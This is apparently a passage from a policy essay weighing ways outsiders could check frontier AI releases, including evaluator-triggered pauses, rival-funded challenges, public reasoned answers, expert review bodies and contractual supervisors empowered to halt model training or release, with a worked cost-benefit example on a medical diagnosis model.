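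Access to the developer's information could solve the problem if the company's own tests had produced the same result, but if nobody had run the right test, only a pause would help. Suppose a three-week pause costs the developer and its customers $12 million, and a dangerous release would do $1 billion of harm. If a pause always let the evaluator prove a real danger and prevent that harm, allowing pauses would be worthwhile as long as at least one alarm in about 83 was correct.

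That standard seems easy to meet, but critics would raise more alarms, some of them much weaker, once they knew that a single unrepeated result could trigger a three-week pause. A law could limit this by reserving the pause for accredited evaluators and allowing each one pause a year. An evaluator would then probably save its pause for a danger it took seriously.

### A rival that pays for the challenge

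A company might fund a safety challenge to a competitor's model because it is about to launch its own, though the flaw it finds could still be real. A similar case occurred in June 2026, when another company's report of a flaw led to the order against Claude Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly talked to US officials beforehand. Amazon sells its own AI models but is also a major investor in Anthropic, so its motives are unclear.

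Sexton compares the order with the treatment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he says had similar capabilities but faced no such restriction. He asks whether officials would have acted the same way if someone had reported a flaw in that model. A true complaint can therefore still distort competition if officials investigate only the company it concerns.

Ayres and Braithwaite accept self-interested challengers. They suggest that flour millers might be the best check on collusion to keep wheat prices high, and car rental firms the best check on the quality of cars. But these are customers, who gain when the product gets cheaper or better, whereas a direct competitor gains from delaying a product even if it is perfectly safe. Hospitals that buy AI systems, or insurers that cover losses from cyberattacks, would be better third parties than rival AI developers.

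Banning rivals from reporting flaws would waste their expertise. It would be better to make challengers disclose who funds them and to run the same test on every comparable model, including the funder's. A company would then have little reason to pay for a complaint if it knew its own model would fail the same test.

### A safer design that costs more lives

Suppose a model helps doctors diagnose diseases, but criminals can also misuse it. Critics want the developer to offer it only through approved hospitals, which would reduce misuse but also mean that fewer patients benefited. The figures here are invented:

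| | Planned release | Hospitals only |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by better diagnosis | 1,000 | 700 |
| Deaths from ordinary misuse | 100 | 10 |
| Net lives saved | 900 | 690 |
| Expected deaths from a catastrophe | 500 | 50 |
| Net lives saved, including the catastrophe | 400 | 640 |

If ordinary misuse is the only risk counted, the restriction prevents 90 deaths but stops the model from saving 300 lives. A law based only on the harm a model does would still require the restriction. Sexton, who favours mandatory vetting, acknowledges that slow approval has drawbacks, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that US regulators approved in 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia.

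In the last two rows, the planned release is assumed to have a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills 50,000 people, and the restriction to cut that chance to 0.1%. On these assumptions, the restriction saves more lives overall. If the chance of disaster were below about 0.5%, and the restriction still cut it by 90%, the planned release would save more lives. Nobody can currently estimate the chance of such a disaster that precisely, so reasonable people who agree on everything else could still reach opposite conclusions.

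This case counts against single-issue outsiders, because a group that exists to prevent AI disasters has little reason to speak for patients. It does not show that the developer should decide, because the developer estimates how many lives the model would save and profits from a high estimate. A body required to hear from both patients and safety critics would be better placed to decide than either the developer or a single-issue group. It would have to determine whether deaths among bystanders, who get nothing from the model, should count the same as deaths among patients the model might have saved.

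### A right to a reasoned public answer

A legislature could require developers to answer serious safety objections publicly before a release, without letting critics block it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the person responsible for such decisions to be named, so that nobody can later blame a committee.

A rival would gain little from this right, because answering takes up the developer's staff time but does not keep the product off the market. In the medical example, the developer could defend its choice by pointing to the patients it expected to help. Rosenbacke and colleagues want later reviews to judge the quality of the decision rather than its outcome. Otherwise, developers might behave like surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients.

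The evaluator with three weeks of testing left would gain less from a required answer. Its warning would be on the record, which might make the company more careful, but the company would still release the model. Bagley's questions about official explanations also apply here. Legislators would have to decide how detailed an answer must be, whether a court can review it and what happens if it is inadequate. If courts reviewed every answer closely, developers would write very long ones, as US agencies do with their environmental studies.

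### An expert body that can trigger an official review

An expert body could examine outsiders' warnings and pass the serious ones to an official, who would have to decide whether to act. The EU's scientific panel and the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers are early versions of this, but officials can decline to act on what they report. A stronger version would give the official ten days to restrict the model or publish reasons for not doing so.

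This arrangement would answer several objections. The experts would know enough to reject weak claims, an accountable official would make the decision, and a captured official would find it harder to ignore a warning quietly. It could also help the evaluator whose result had not been repeated, if the experts could order the developer to allow more tests and delay the launch for those ten days.

Much would depend on who appointed the experts and whether developers paid them. Sexton also warns that leaving the final decision to the commerce secretary exposes it to politics. A president who favoured one company could still protect it, but would have to publish a reason.

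### A contract that gives an outsider a stop

Developers could also give an outsider the power to stop them before any law requires it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor inside each company, with an employee's access and the authority to halt a short list of actions. The list would include training models with more than a set amount of computing power, releasing models above a set level of ability, and letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox. Developers would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company could pay or dismiss its own supervisor.

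The supervisor would normally put a question to a named senior manager first, then go to the company's board, and then to the independent body. In an emergency, the supervisor could order a short stop, which only the independent body could extend, and the company would have the right to a fast appeal. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they may have a commercial interest in the idea.

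Supervision by contract has a precedent in banking. Before the Federal Reserve existed, New York's banks policed one another through a clearing house, which inspected members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel any that failed inspection. A bank that left would have lost a valuable service, but an AI developer could leave its contract if an order to stop threatened years of work, or move the work to a country the contract did not cover. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business.

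They also want the stops to take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, so that no company has to hold back alone. This would help with the competition problem, but it might expose developers to antitrust claims. Ball notes that even sharing safety information directly could do that, and a joint agreement about when to halt releases would probably attract more suspicion.

It would also be hard to tell whether the stop worked. The study of Australian regulators found that some had drastic powers, such as closing a broadcaster or halting an oil rig, but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that companies cooperate with such regulators because the threat is serious, though the Australian study could not measure how effective the regulators were. If a supervisor never used the stop on an AI company, the developer might be behaving well, or the supervisor might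 be afraid to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have independent observers watch the supervisor test the stop, which would at least show that the company could and would obey it.
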